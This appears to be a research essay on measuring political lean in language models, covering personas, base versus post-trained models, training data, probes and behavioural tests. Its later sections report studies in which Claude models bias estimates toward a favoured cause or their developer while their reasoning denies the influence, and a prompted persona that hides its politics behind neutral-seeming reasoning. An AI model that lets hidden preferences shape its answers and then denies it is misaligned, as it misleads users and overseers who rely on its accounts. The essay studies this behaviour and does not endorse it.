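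Personas with no stated politics could help separate the two interpretations. A researcher could tell the model to be a mathematician, a ship's cook or a wedding planner, score the same policy questions, and separately ask the model how such a person would probably answer. The scores should stay close to the default if the lean belongs to the model, but follow the politics the model associates with each job if the lean belongs to the assistant character.

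Until someone runs a test like this, a claim about a model's lean should name the persona it applies to. The evidence supports saying that Llama 3.1 8B leans liberal when the system prompt is empty, but not that it is secretly liberal, because one sentence in the prompt can reverse the reading. If every reading belongs to a persona, an assistant that withholds a verdict may have no view of its own.

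### A stability calculation

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, give a way to put a number on stability. They split the variance of a model's responses into a part that comes from what the user wants, a part that comes from how the user words it, and a part that remains when the same prompt is repeated. Huang and colleagues used the same split for their political ratings. A probe reading the end of a fixed prompt gives the same score every time, so only two parts remain:

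B = the variance of the questions' average scores

W = the variance between rewordings of one question, averaged over the questions

share due to the question = B / (B + W)

The scores below are invented. They cover four questions with five rewordings each. Each score is the number of standard deviations from the average for neutral prompts, and positive scores are on the liberal side.

| Question | Scores for the five rewordings | Average | Variance |
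|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.020 |
| Minimum wage | 0.5, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.040 |
| Gun permits | 0.4, −0.3, 0.6, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.116 |
| Immigration quotas | −0.6, 0.2, −0.4, 0.1, −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.092 |

The four averages have a mean of 0.4 and lie 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6 away from it, so

B = (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.20

W = (0.020 + 0.040 + 0.116 + 0.092) / 4 = 0.067

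share = 0.20 / 0.267 = 75%

Three quarters of the variation in scores comes from the question and one quarter from the wording. This estimate is rough because there are only four questions. The standard formula for normally distributed scores gives a 95% interval of about 37% to 98% for the question's share.

Even an exact 75% wouldn't make every reading usable. The congestion charge and the minimum wage score on the liberal side in all five wordings, but gun permits and immigration quotas each change sign in two of the five. The researcher can report a liberal reading for the first two questions and should report that the other two have no stable reading.

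The share can also be low when every score leans the same way. If all four questions averaged 1.0, with the same variation between rewordings, B would be 0 and the share would be 0%, even though all 20 scores would be on the liberal side. Researchers should therefore report the average score and the number of sign changes alongside the share.

The same arithmetic works for personas, but the result depends heavily on which personas the researcher picks. Suppose a liberal persona adds 1.5 to every score above, a conservative one subtracts 1.5, and an empty system prompt changes nothing. The variance between these three prompts is 1.5, which is 85% of the new total variance. If a mathematician who adds 0.1 and a cook who subtracts 0.1 replaced the liberal and conservative personas, the share would be about 2%.

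Published audits of written answers differ in this way. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven leading models 12 ideological personas, some of them extreme. The persona explained about 88% of the variance on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. They contrast this with an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, which kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance.

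## Comparing the lean with the base model and the training data

A stable readout from an aligned model doesn't show whether the lean came from the base model or from post-training. Post-training may have introduced it through the same example answers that taught the model to sound balanced.

### Survey answers before and after post-training

The simplest approach is to give the base and aligned versions of a model the same survey. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, did this with three pairs of models, using 46 policy questions from each of two editions of the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. Each model answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most common answer. They placed the models on a scale fitted to the voters'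 answers, with Democrats on the negative side.

| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 survey | Shift to the left, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The base models scored within about a point of voters who lean towards neither party, except for Llama on the 2022 survey. Llama scored −1.73 there, between weak and strong Democrats. All three aligned models scored around −2.75 on that survey, close to the strong Democrats' average of −3.06. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it.

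Two other studies found the same pattern in older models. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) asked 11 models about 89 political statements, using three wordings and ten ways of asking for a response. The base models scored around zero overall, and the aligned models were further left in all three open-weight families. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) gave models three political quizzes ten times each. On average, base models scored close to the centre and chat models scored to the left of it.

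### Why a central score may be noise

A base model has learned to continue documents rather than answer questions. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* that when they simply asked base models a yes/no question, usually neither "yes" nor "no" was among the ten most likely next tokens.

To get usable answers, they showed each model 60 policy questions with one Swiss member of parliament's answers, then had it predict that politician's answer to another question. They repeated this for 192 politicians and seven target questions. The base version of OLMo 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, predicted "no" all 1,222 times, though it didn't always predict "no" when given fewer examples. Post-training did little to change this, as the aligned version still predicted "no" 1,156 times.

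On a survey where "no" is the liberal answer to half the questions, a model like this would look like a perfect centrist.

Aldahoul and colleagues did check for one such habit. They dropped a fourth pair, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever answer came first. The three remaining base models gave the same answer in both orders for more than 85% of questions. This rules out a strong preference for an answer's position, but not for a particular word. A model that always answers "Support" would also give the same answer in both orders, and it would score near the centre if supporting the policy is the liberal answer about as often as the conservative one. Asking each question in a reversed form, as Huang did with "approve" and "oppose", would detect this.

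The base models did in fact express a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative positions, while the aligned models were about as consistent as strong partisans. Aldahoul and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training also makes a model's politics more coherent. But their measure of consistency is the variance of answers coded as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal), and for such answers

variance = 1 − (average answer)²

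A model that gives half its answers to each side has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If 80% of its answers are liberal, the average is −0.6 and the variance is 0.64. Any model that moves from the centre to the left will therefore look more consistent, so this result adds little information beyond the shift.

The scores near the political centre that Faulborn and colleagues found have a similar weakness. For each statement they also used a version with the opposite politics, and a model that agrees with both counts as unbiased. This is a sensible definition of bias, but it gives a model with contradictory answers the same score as a moderate one. The wording of the prompt also greatly affected base models' scores. The smallest Llama 2 looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "Please respond to the provided statement."

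Rozado also used three measures that don't require the model to choose an answer, and base models leaned slightly left on all of them. He compared the phrases in their writing with those used by each party in Congress, had GPT-4o-mini judge the slant of their policy recommendations, and measured how positively they wrote about 290 public figures. He suggests the lean may not have shown up in the quizzes because base models often answer them incoherently.

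The phrase measure may tilt left, though. A model that Rozado trained to be right-wing used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, possibly because Democratic phrases like "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than Republican ones like "balanced budget". He also warns that incoherent text makes all four measures noisy for base models.

The method of Haller and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because its examples get both versions of a model to answer "yes" or "no". They define bias as the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes. On the statement that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time, Llama 3.1 70B moved clearly away from the conservative answer, from a bias of +21 percentage points before post-training to −27 after. But the average size of the bias over all seven questions rose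 only from 9.2 to 9.4 points, and none of the open models leaned consistently liberal or conservative.

So the leftward shift may depend on how the researcher asks. But this study is weak evidence against the shift, because it has only seven target questions and the 60 answers in the prompt show the model whose politics to imitate. I think the surveys give good reason to believe that post-training moves answers to the left, but much less reason to believe that base models start in the middle.

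### Political skew in the training text

Another way to look for the origin of a lean is to examine the training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models, leaving out code and mathematics. For OLMo 3, they also had the data from two stages of post-training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference optimisation*, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely.

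| Training data | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

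Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and Gemma's label was used when they disagreed. "Neutral" covered both non-political text and political text that takes no evident side.

On 2,923 news articles with human labels, this method caught 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. If missed documents were the only errors, the real ratio for OLMo 3's main pretraining data would be higher, about 1.77 × 0.75/0.59 = 2.25.

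False alarms could push the ratio the other way. Neutral articles made up 39% of the news test, but neutral documents make up about 94% of the pretraining data, so even a low error rate on them could produce many false alarms. If the method labeled 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning and none as right-leaning, those mistakes would account for about a quarter of the left-leaning total, and the real ratio would be about 1.3.

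The direction of the skew is more certain than its size. Ceron and colleagues also counted news articles by the known leaning of their outlets, a method that needs no classifier, and found more left-leaning than right-leaning news in the pretraining data of both OLMo 3 and Falcon 2.

A surplus of left-leaning documents doesn't show which side they take on a given issue. Ceron and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, including a larger welfare state, restrictive migration policy and environmental protection. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the text's stance is

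(S − O) / (S + O)

For example, 300 supporting documents and 100 opposing ones give a stance of 0.5. To measure the models' stances on the same issues, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice applications. They asked about each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers for each way of asking.

Models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average across seven pairings. The correlation was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and its main pretraining data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's correlation with the fine-tuning data was 0.96. Pythia's correlation with its data, 0.66, was not statistically significant, and many of its answers were invalid.

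Each correlation rests on only eight issues, so the uncertainty is large. Falcon's is 0.88, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.98. And the pretraining datasets take nearly the same stances as one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model has a correlation of r with its own data, and that data has a correlation of s with another dataset, then the model's correlation with the other dataset can't be lower than

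rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

With r = 0.88 and s = 0.96, this lower bound is 0.71. Falcon's stances would therefore also match the training text of another company's model quite well. So the correlation is consistent with models' political leanings coming from web text in general, but it can't show that a model's lean came from particular data.

Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish cause. The GPT-J model's probe scores moved to the right after it was trained on 4chan posts. This is better evidence that training text can shift a readout, although those posts were far more slanted than a normal pretraining set.

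### How skewed text and a central base model can both be true

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the stances. If the training text has stances of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.4 on three issues and a model has stances of 0.06, 0.04 and −0.04, their correlation is 1 even though the model is almost neutral. The OLMo 3 base model looks somewhat like this. It leans in the same direction as the later versions but more weakly, and its stance on two of the eight issues can't be distinguished from zero.

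A weak lean may not fully explain the survey results of Aldahoul and colleagues, though, because keeping the most common of ten answers exaggerates a consistent tilt. If a base model gave the liberal answer 60% of the time on every question, and its ten answers were independent, the most common answer would be liberal on about 34 of the 46 questions (splitting ties evenly). The base models' tilts may be weaker than that or differ in direction from question to question. Many of the answers may also depend on something other than policy, such as a bias toward the word "Support".

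Even when its training text is skewed, a base model learns to predict what each document's author will write next, whoever the author is, which is different from taking a side. In *The Neutral Mask*, the base Llama continued a prompt about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the Foundation's own voice, and used "we" when continuing one about the American Civil Liberties Union. A survey question gives few clues about who is answering, so the model may produce a mixture of plausible answers.

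With 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, 64% of partisan documents are left-leaning. A model that sampled its answers in that proportion would have an average stance of 0.28 to the left on a scale from −1 to 1. If only a fifth of its answers depended on the policy in question, and the rest came from balanced noise, the measured stance would fall to about 0.06. (This is a sketch and not an estimate, since the share of documents needn't equal the share of answers.)

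Post-training then narrows the mixture to the answers of one character, the assistant, and can exaggerate any imbalance in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with controlled data in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They then trained three base models on both groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

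The agreement score is the number of answers that match one group's majority, divided by the number that match either group's. Suppose 60% of the training answers are Democratic and the trained model gives 75 Democratic answers and 25 Republican ones. Its agreement score is 0.75, so it has amplified the imbalance by 0.15. In the experiments, all five sequences of training methods amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. The models moved in the same direction, but less far, on questions that it didn't cover.

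This is a plausible explanation for why an aligned model leans left when its base model is near the centre. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 is much more skewed than its pretraining data, and a model that learns a lean on some political questions can apply it to others. But Liu and colleagues trained only on survey answers, while only 2.6% of OLMo 3's fine-tuning documents have a political lean, so the effect in ordinary post-training may be smaller. The models' answers also stayed close to the proportions in the data when they reasoned before answering.

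Fine-tuning can teach models to withhold a stance in the same way. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular sets of example answers, WildChat and Alpaca, and tracked the models' stances on topics such as immigration. WildChat contains real conversations with an old version of ChatGPT, which tended to answer neutrally, while Alpaca contains synthetic tasks.

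Training a small Llama 3 on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca instead raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised support for immigration by 0.15. Most of the change came early in training. Preference optimisation on a standard dataset usually changed the stances less, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the better and worse answers in the dataset taking similar stances.

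A model can become neutral by imitating neutral answers, without a separate step that hides an existing opinion. But a neutral written answer after WildChat training doesn't show whether the base model's tilt is still present in the trained model's activations.

A lean that first appears during post-training could still have come from pretraining. Developers often train a *reward model*, which scores answers so that the main model can learn to produce better ones. They usually build it from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models inherit value biases from the models they start from. The main model could then pick up those biases by training on the reward model's scores.

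### Moral concepts across training

Activations could show whether a lean was present before the model learned to answer questions. The best evidence so far concerns moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of base and aligned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

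They found a direction for each foundation by comparing the average activations for about 200 short scenarios with those for a contrasting set, such as breaches of ordinary social norms. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation scored higher along its direction than posts about social norms.

In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed a statistically significant separation. Some of the separations were slight, since the reported lower limit for the AUC is only 0.55. The AUCs are also inflated because each comes from the layer with the greatest separation for that combination. Even so, the results are fairly strong evidence that pretraining alone gives a model some representation of all five foundations.

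In these representations, post-training sharpened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen 2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues measured the change at the layer that worked best in the base model, so that choice could explain some of the apparent loss in Qwen.

Post-training also changed how much the concepts affect answers. When the researchers steered along the foundation directions, the effect on a moral questionnaire was over three times as large in the aligned Llama 3.1 8B as in its base version. In the Qwen models, the effect was two to four times smaller after post-training than before. So a concept can survive from pretraining while its influence on what the model writes changes considerably.

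In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed the model OLMo 3 7B through 25 checkpoints of pretraining and post-training. The *moral subspace* is the small region of activation space spanned by three directions, each of which separates moral from neutral texts in a different dataset.

A probe could tell moral from neutral content with 100% accuracy at every checkpoint. The cosine between the early and fully pretrained directions was already 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then reduced the cosine with the pretrained direction to 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees. It stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

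Every checkpoint scored 100%, so the test can't show whether anything improved from one to the next. In the earlier study of six moral concerns, Reblitz-Richardson also found perfect accuracy in the much smaller OLMo 2 1B, but the test sets had only 8 to 16 examples. Even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

Such tests can also be too easy. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examined 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B with sentences that differ in one loaded word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted". A probe could separate them after 1,000 training steps, but this mostly measures how soon the model distinguishes moral vocabulary. In a harder test, a probe was trained on three kinds of sentence construction and tested on a fourth. On the final checkpoint, it scored 0.848, while a classifier that only counted words scored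 0.598. So the model had learned to represent more than vocabulary, and the study found that this ability also emerged early in pretraining.

#### Inherited concepts and inherited verdicts

None of these experiments shows that an aligned model inherits its verdicts. A probe that separates moral from neutral text gives similar scores to a speech for abortion rights and a speech against them, because both are full of moral content. A direction for sanctity likewise shows only that the model can recognise concern about sanctity.

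The same concepts can also support opposite verdicts. Suppose that a prompt about banning abortion scores 0.6 on care for the pregnant woman and 0.8 on sanctity of life, and that a base model subtracts the care score from the sanctity score. The result is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, slightly in favour of a ban. If post-training gives care one and a half times as much weight, the result becomes 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, against a ban. Both directions and both scores are exactly as they were in the base model. (A real model needn't combine them this simply.)

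Two aligned versions of the same base model can act differently despite their shared pretraining, as a comparison of Meta's and Ai2's post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B shows. Ai2 calls its version Tulu 3. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked both models which action was right in a scenario and, in a separate conversation, had them choose an action as the person involved. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can protect jobs by reporting a shorter emergency-room wait than the true one.

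Under pressure, Meta's version sometimes chose an action that it had judged wrong. The test detected no such gap between judgment and action in Tulu 3, though it could have missed a small one. The two versions have the same pretraining, so the difference must come from post-training. But these scenarios test honesty and rule-following, so the result doesn't show that the two versions would differ on abortion or taxation.

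### A fair comparison

To test whether an aligned model inherits its political lean from the base model, a researcher would have to check whether both models' activations indicate the same side on the same contested items. No known study does this. Aldahoul and colleagues compare political answers without using activations, and Yu and colleagues use activations to look for concepts rather than a political lean. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam applies the aligned model's partisan direction to the base model but notes that reading partisanship from the base model would require its own probe.

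Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, come closest to the right form of comparison, though only for answers and not for politics. They gave OLMo 3 7B 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They then put every request into 30 everyday scenarios, for instance by asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. For each request they calculated

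depth = (share of direct answers that give the top answer) × (share of scenario answers that give the same one)

After supervised fine-tuning, the model chose the monarch every time it was asked directly and in 93% of scenarios, for a depth of 0.93. When asked for a random number, it output 42 in 73% of direct answers but only 13% of scenarios, for a depth of 0.09.

Vo and colleagues then checked, request by request, whether the base model had the same top answer. It did for 21% of the repeated answers with a depth of 0.1 or less, and for 62% of those with a depth above 0.8. Answers that stay the same when the scenario changes are therefore more likely to come from pretraining. But the monarch may simply be the most frequently mentioned butterfly, so any model trained on English text might choose it. Comparing the fine-tuned OLMo with another developer's base model would show how much of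 the match is specific to OLMo.

A political version could work as follows.

1. Use the same items for every checkpoint, perhaps 100 or more contested questions, each with a statement for both sides. OLMo 3 suits this well because Ai2 has released the base model and the later stages.

2. Establish an anchor for each checkpoint separately. Each version has to pick sides in both orders and with the question reversed, so that a model that says "no" to everything ends up with no position instead of a central one.

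3. Match the prompt format. A short list of nonpolitical questions with a balanced mix of "yes" and "no" answers can show a base model what kind of reply is needed without giving it a political example to copy. Haller and colleagues found that the last example has a strong influence, so its answer should vary. The aligned model needs to receive the same plain text, and also a second run in its usual chat template. In *Principled Under Pressure*, reading OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 outside their templates reversed one of the results, but Meta's version didn't have this problem. The two runs of the aligned model would reveal such an effect before anyone mistook it for a result of post-training.

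4. Fit a separate probe to each checkpoint, using the same training and test questions. If political directions rotate as much as the moral ones did in OLMo 3, a difference of 1 along the base model's direction appears as only about 0.76 along the aligned model's. Someone who used a single probe for both could mistake the rotation for a weaker lean.

5. Compare the sides item by item, not just on average.

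An invented example with 100 items shows why averages aren't enough. In both cases below, the base model favours the left on 60 items and the aligned model favours it on 80.

| Base model's side | If the aligned model keeps most sides | If it chooses independently |
|---|---|---|
| Left (60 items) | 60 left, 0 right | 48 left, 12 right |
| Right (40 items) | 20 left, 20 right | 32 left, 8 right |
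| Items on which both agree | 80 | 56 |

A survey average would shift by 20 points in both cases, but 56% agreement is what we would expect by chance, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.55 when the aligned model keeps most of the base model's sides and 0 when it chooses independently. With 100 items, the 95% interval around 80% agreement runs from about 71% to 87%, which is well above 56%, so the experiment could distinguish the two cases.

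The researcher also has to allow for noise in the base model's readouts, because disagreement caused by noise would otherwise look like evidence that post-training had replaced the lean. Suppose two sets of rewordings put the base model on the same side for only 75% of the items. If mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, each readout is right about 85% of the time. Even a completely inherited lean would produce only about 85% agreement with a perfectly measured aligned model.

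High agreement alone wouldn't prove that the model inherited its lean from pretraining, because post-training data may favour the same sides as the pretraining data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes an experiment on cognitive biases designed to separate the two causes by swapping instruction data between different base models. A bias that comes from pretraining should stay with the base model whatever the instruction data, while biases that come from post-training should be similar in models trained on the same instruction data.

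For politics, a researcher could fine-tune both OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 on each of two datasets and fit a probe to each of the four resulting models. The most useful items would be those on which the two base models lean in opposite directions. On those items, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should lean in opposite directions if they inherit the lean from their base models, and in the same direction if they learn it from the dataset.

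## Checking the reading against behaviour elsewhere

Suppose a readout indicates that a model favours a congestion charge, and the result holds under every rewording of the prompt. If the model does favour the charge, this should have some effect on its answers when it isn't asked for an opinion, for instance when it estimates how much traffic enters the city. If the readout predicts nothing beyond the prompts it came from, there is little reason to call the result a leaning.

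Opinion questions are a poor test for this difference because developers train models to withhold verdicts on them. Requests for advice are a better test, and models do criticise users more often when the users oppose the side the model picks under forced choice. But a request for advice still raises the contested question. A stricter test uses a task where the model's side should be irrelevant.

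### Estimates with something at stake

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) built a set of such tasks. A model's values leak when they influence its answer against the user's wishes. The leakage is covert if someone who took the model's statements at face value would think the answer unbiased. To measure leakage, they wrote prompts that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, sampled many answers to each, and compared the answers.

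In one task, the model estimates an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet with a friend, under which they will donate to "some good cause" if the estimate exceeds a threshold and to "some bad cause" otherwise. A second version swaps the causes. The threshold is the median of the model's own answers without the bet, so the estimates of a model unaffected by the bet should favour the good cause about half the time. Each model answered nine such questions 100 times in each version.

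Suppose the bet pushes a share b of the answers to the good side and the rest split evenly. The share on the good side is then

p = b + (1 − b)/2, so b = 2p − 1.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, b was about 0.8, so roughly 90% of their answers were on the good side. For GPT-5.6, b was 0.16, so 58% were.

The reasoning that models write before they answer shows how this can happen. In one run, Opus 4.6's estimate had to be below 40 million spots for the good cause to get the money. It first calculated 54 million, then 48 million, which it called "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". It then revised the estimate to 41 million and finally to 36 million.

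No single answer proves bias, since an unbiased model would also answer on the good side half the time. But the totals give a minimum number of false denials. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are on the good side, so that b = 0.8 and 80 answers are biased. Suppose also that the reasoning behind those 90 contains an admission of influence in 20 cases, a mention of possible bias in 10 and a denial of any influence in 60. Even if all 30 admissions and mentions belong to biased answers, the other 50 biased answers must come with denials, so at least 50 of the 60 denials are false.

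By this method, false denials made up a large share of the bias in Claude models, while Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause. For closed models, the researchers mostly had only summaries of the reasoning. In the full reasoning they examined from Opus 4.8, the model almost always denied the influence and never admitted it. Models of all families mostly did not mention the bet in their final answers.

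A model that falsely denies its politics affected an answer may not be lying. Betley and colleagues suggest that a model may intend to be unbiased and be unable to detect that it is failing. Either way, asking the model cannot replace comparing answers.

The bet has some weaknesses as a measure of values. When the estimate only decided whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, so part of their bias may come from accommodating the user. The effect also depends on the setting. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service cut the bias of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by more than half, and adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation nearly eliminated it in Opus 4.7, so a political version of the bet could miss a lean if the model recognises the test.

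### Favouring the developer

Two other tasks test whether models favour the company that made them. In the first, a user thinking of investing in a named AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. In the second, the user shares a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that tags a company, and asks how likely language models are to lead to human-level AI, whichever company gets there. The table shows how far the estimates moved in favour of the model's developer, compared with prompts that named other companies. The figures are percentage points, averaged over three wordings.

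| Model | AI bubble | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.2 | −3.9 |

Claude models favoured Anthropic, GPT models were neutral, and Gemini slightly disfavoured Google. On the bubble question, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. On the other question, its reasoning mostly didn't mention one. That question is the cleaner test, because a model might reasonably read the bubble question as asking about the company the user wants to invest in.

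Bias can also affect which evidence a model presents. In a third task, a user with an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer asked for relevant research papers. One paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one, which makes the offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user already worked there. In a political version, researchers could count how often a model cites each of several studies of the minimum wage.

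For the bets and the company questions, Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values from the same answers that the values are meant to explain. GPT-5.5's neutral estimates could therefore mean either that it has no preference for OpenAI or that it keeps one out of its answers. Checking a readout of a model's political leaning requires a measure of that leaning from outside the task.

### Random picks that aren't random

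Their activities task has such a measure. They had each model rate 100 weekend activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100 by how much it liked them. In separate conversations, a user described two of the activities and told the model to pick one completely at random. They correlated each activity's rating with how often the model picked it. An unbiased model would have a correlation near 0.

| Model | No tools | With a clock | With a coin flip |
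|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

The clock gives the time to a millionth of a second, so its last digit is random enough if the model chooses a rule in advance, such as even for the first option. But models often read the clock first and chose the rule afterwards. Opus 4.7 preferred a mountain hike to a nightclub, and in two runs it used different rules that both selected the hike. The bias disappeared in both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at the highest reasoning setting.

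The liking ratings may partly reflect judgments of what is good for the user, so Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of each activity's effect on the user's welfare. The liking ratings usually predicted the picks somewhat better, but the welfare ratings were the better predictor for Opus 4.8. The two sets of ratings are too similar to rule out this possibility.

### A political version

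A researcher could test a political readout by keeping this design and replacing the ratings with probe scores. The activities already include a Trump rally, a march to defund the police, a pro-police rally and an anti-abortion march, though the published correlations cover all 100 activities together. The donation bet could also be adapted by having the model estimate how many cars enter a city each day. The user would say that the council will introduce a congestion charge if the estimate exceeds a threshold or, in the other version, if it doesn't. The user should reveal no preference, and the researcher should take the readout from a separate, neutral question about the charge.

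Detecting a small effect requires many answers. If the true share on one side is 58%, as with GPT-5.6, 200 answers give a 95% interval of about 51% to 65%, which barely excludes an even split. With 40 answers, the interval would run from about 43% to 73%.

The readout and the behaviour should also agree on individual issues more often than chance would produce. If each independently pointed left on 80% of issues, they would still match on at least 15 of 20 issues about a third of the time. The readout therefore has to predict the issues on which the model departs from its usual side. It should also predict that model's behaviour better than it predicts another model's.

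Refusals can leave such a test without data. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send money to recipients using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. Models made more attempts for recipients they rated more highly, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.62. But GPT-5.5 refused 47 of 50 requests to pay the Trump campaign and 47 of 50 to pay a Democratic campaign fund, so its persistence is almost no evidence of which party it favours.

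### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for hidden influences without specifying them in advance. They studied seven models that screened job candidates, loan applicants and university applicants. Another language model read a few applications and proposed attributes that might affect decisions. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and the researchers checked whether decisions flipped more often in one direction than the other. They counted a bias as unmentioned if the screening model's reasoning cited the attribute in at most 30% of the flipped cases.

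Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. When the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debts as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

The unmentioned biases shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minority applicants. This pattern could reflect a liberal lean, but training against discrimination could also produce it in a model with no party preference. The variations may also have changed more than the intended attribute, although the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason.

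#### A persona told to hide its politics

Arcuschin and colleagues also ran a political test on the very old GPT-3.5-turbo. They told it to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, never to mention this, and to make its reasoning appear neutral. They then asked whether it agreed with statements from the Political Compass, an online political quiz. Agreement was 14.5 percentage points higher with the Democrat persona than with no persona, and 23.4 points higher with the Republican persona. The reasoning never mentioned the assigned identity.

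An assigned persona is weaker evidence than a default lean would be, because the researcher's prompt supplied both the politics and the instruction to reason neutrally. The test shows that a model can follow a political instruction without revealing it, but not that the model has politics of its own to conceal.

Because the Republican persona caused the larger shift, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the model was already closer to the Democrats by default. But a change in the rate of agreement doesn't measure political distance. Suppose a quiz has five left-wing and five right-wing statements, and a model agrees with only the left-wing ones. If a Republican persona makes it agree with only the right-wing ones, every answer flips, yet the agreement rate stays at 50%. The direct difference between the two personas was also not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The study by Motoki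 and colleagues that inspired the test gives better evidence about the default, since ChatGPT's ordinary answers correlated at 0.96 with its answers as a Democrat and at −0.12 with its answers as a Republican.

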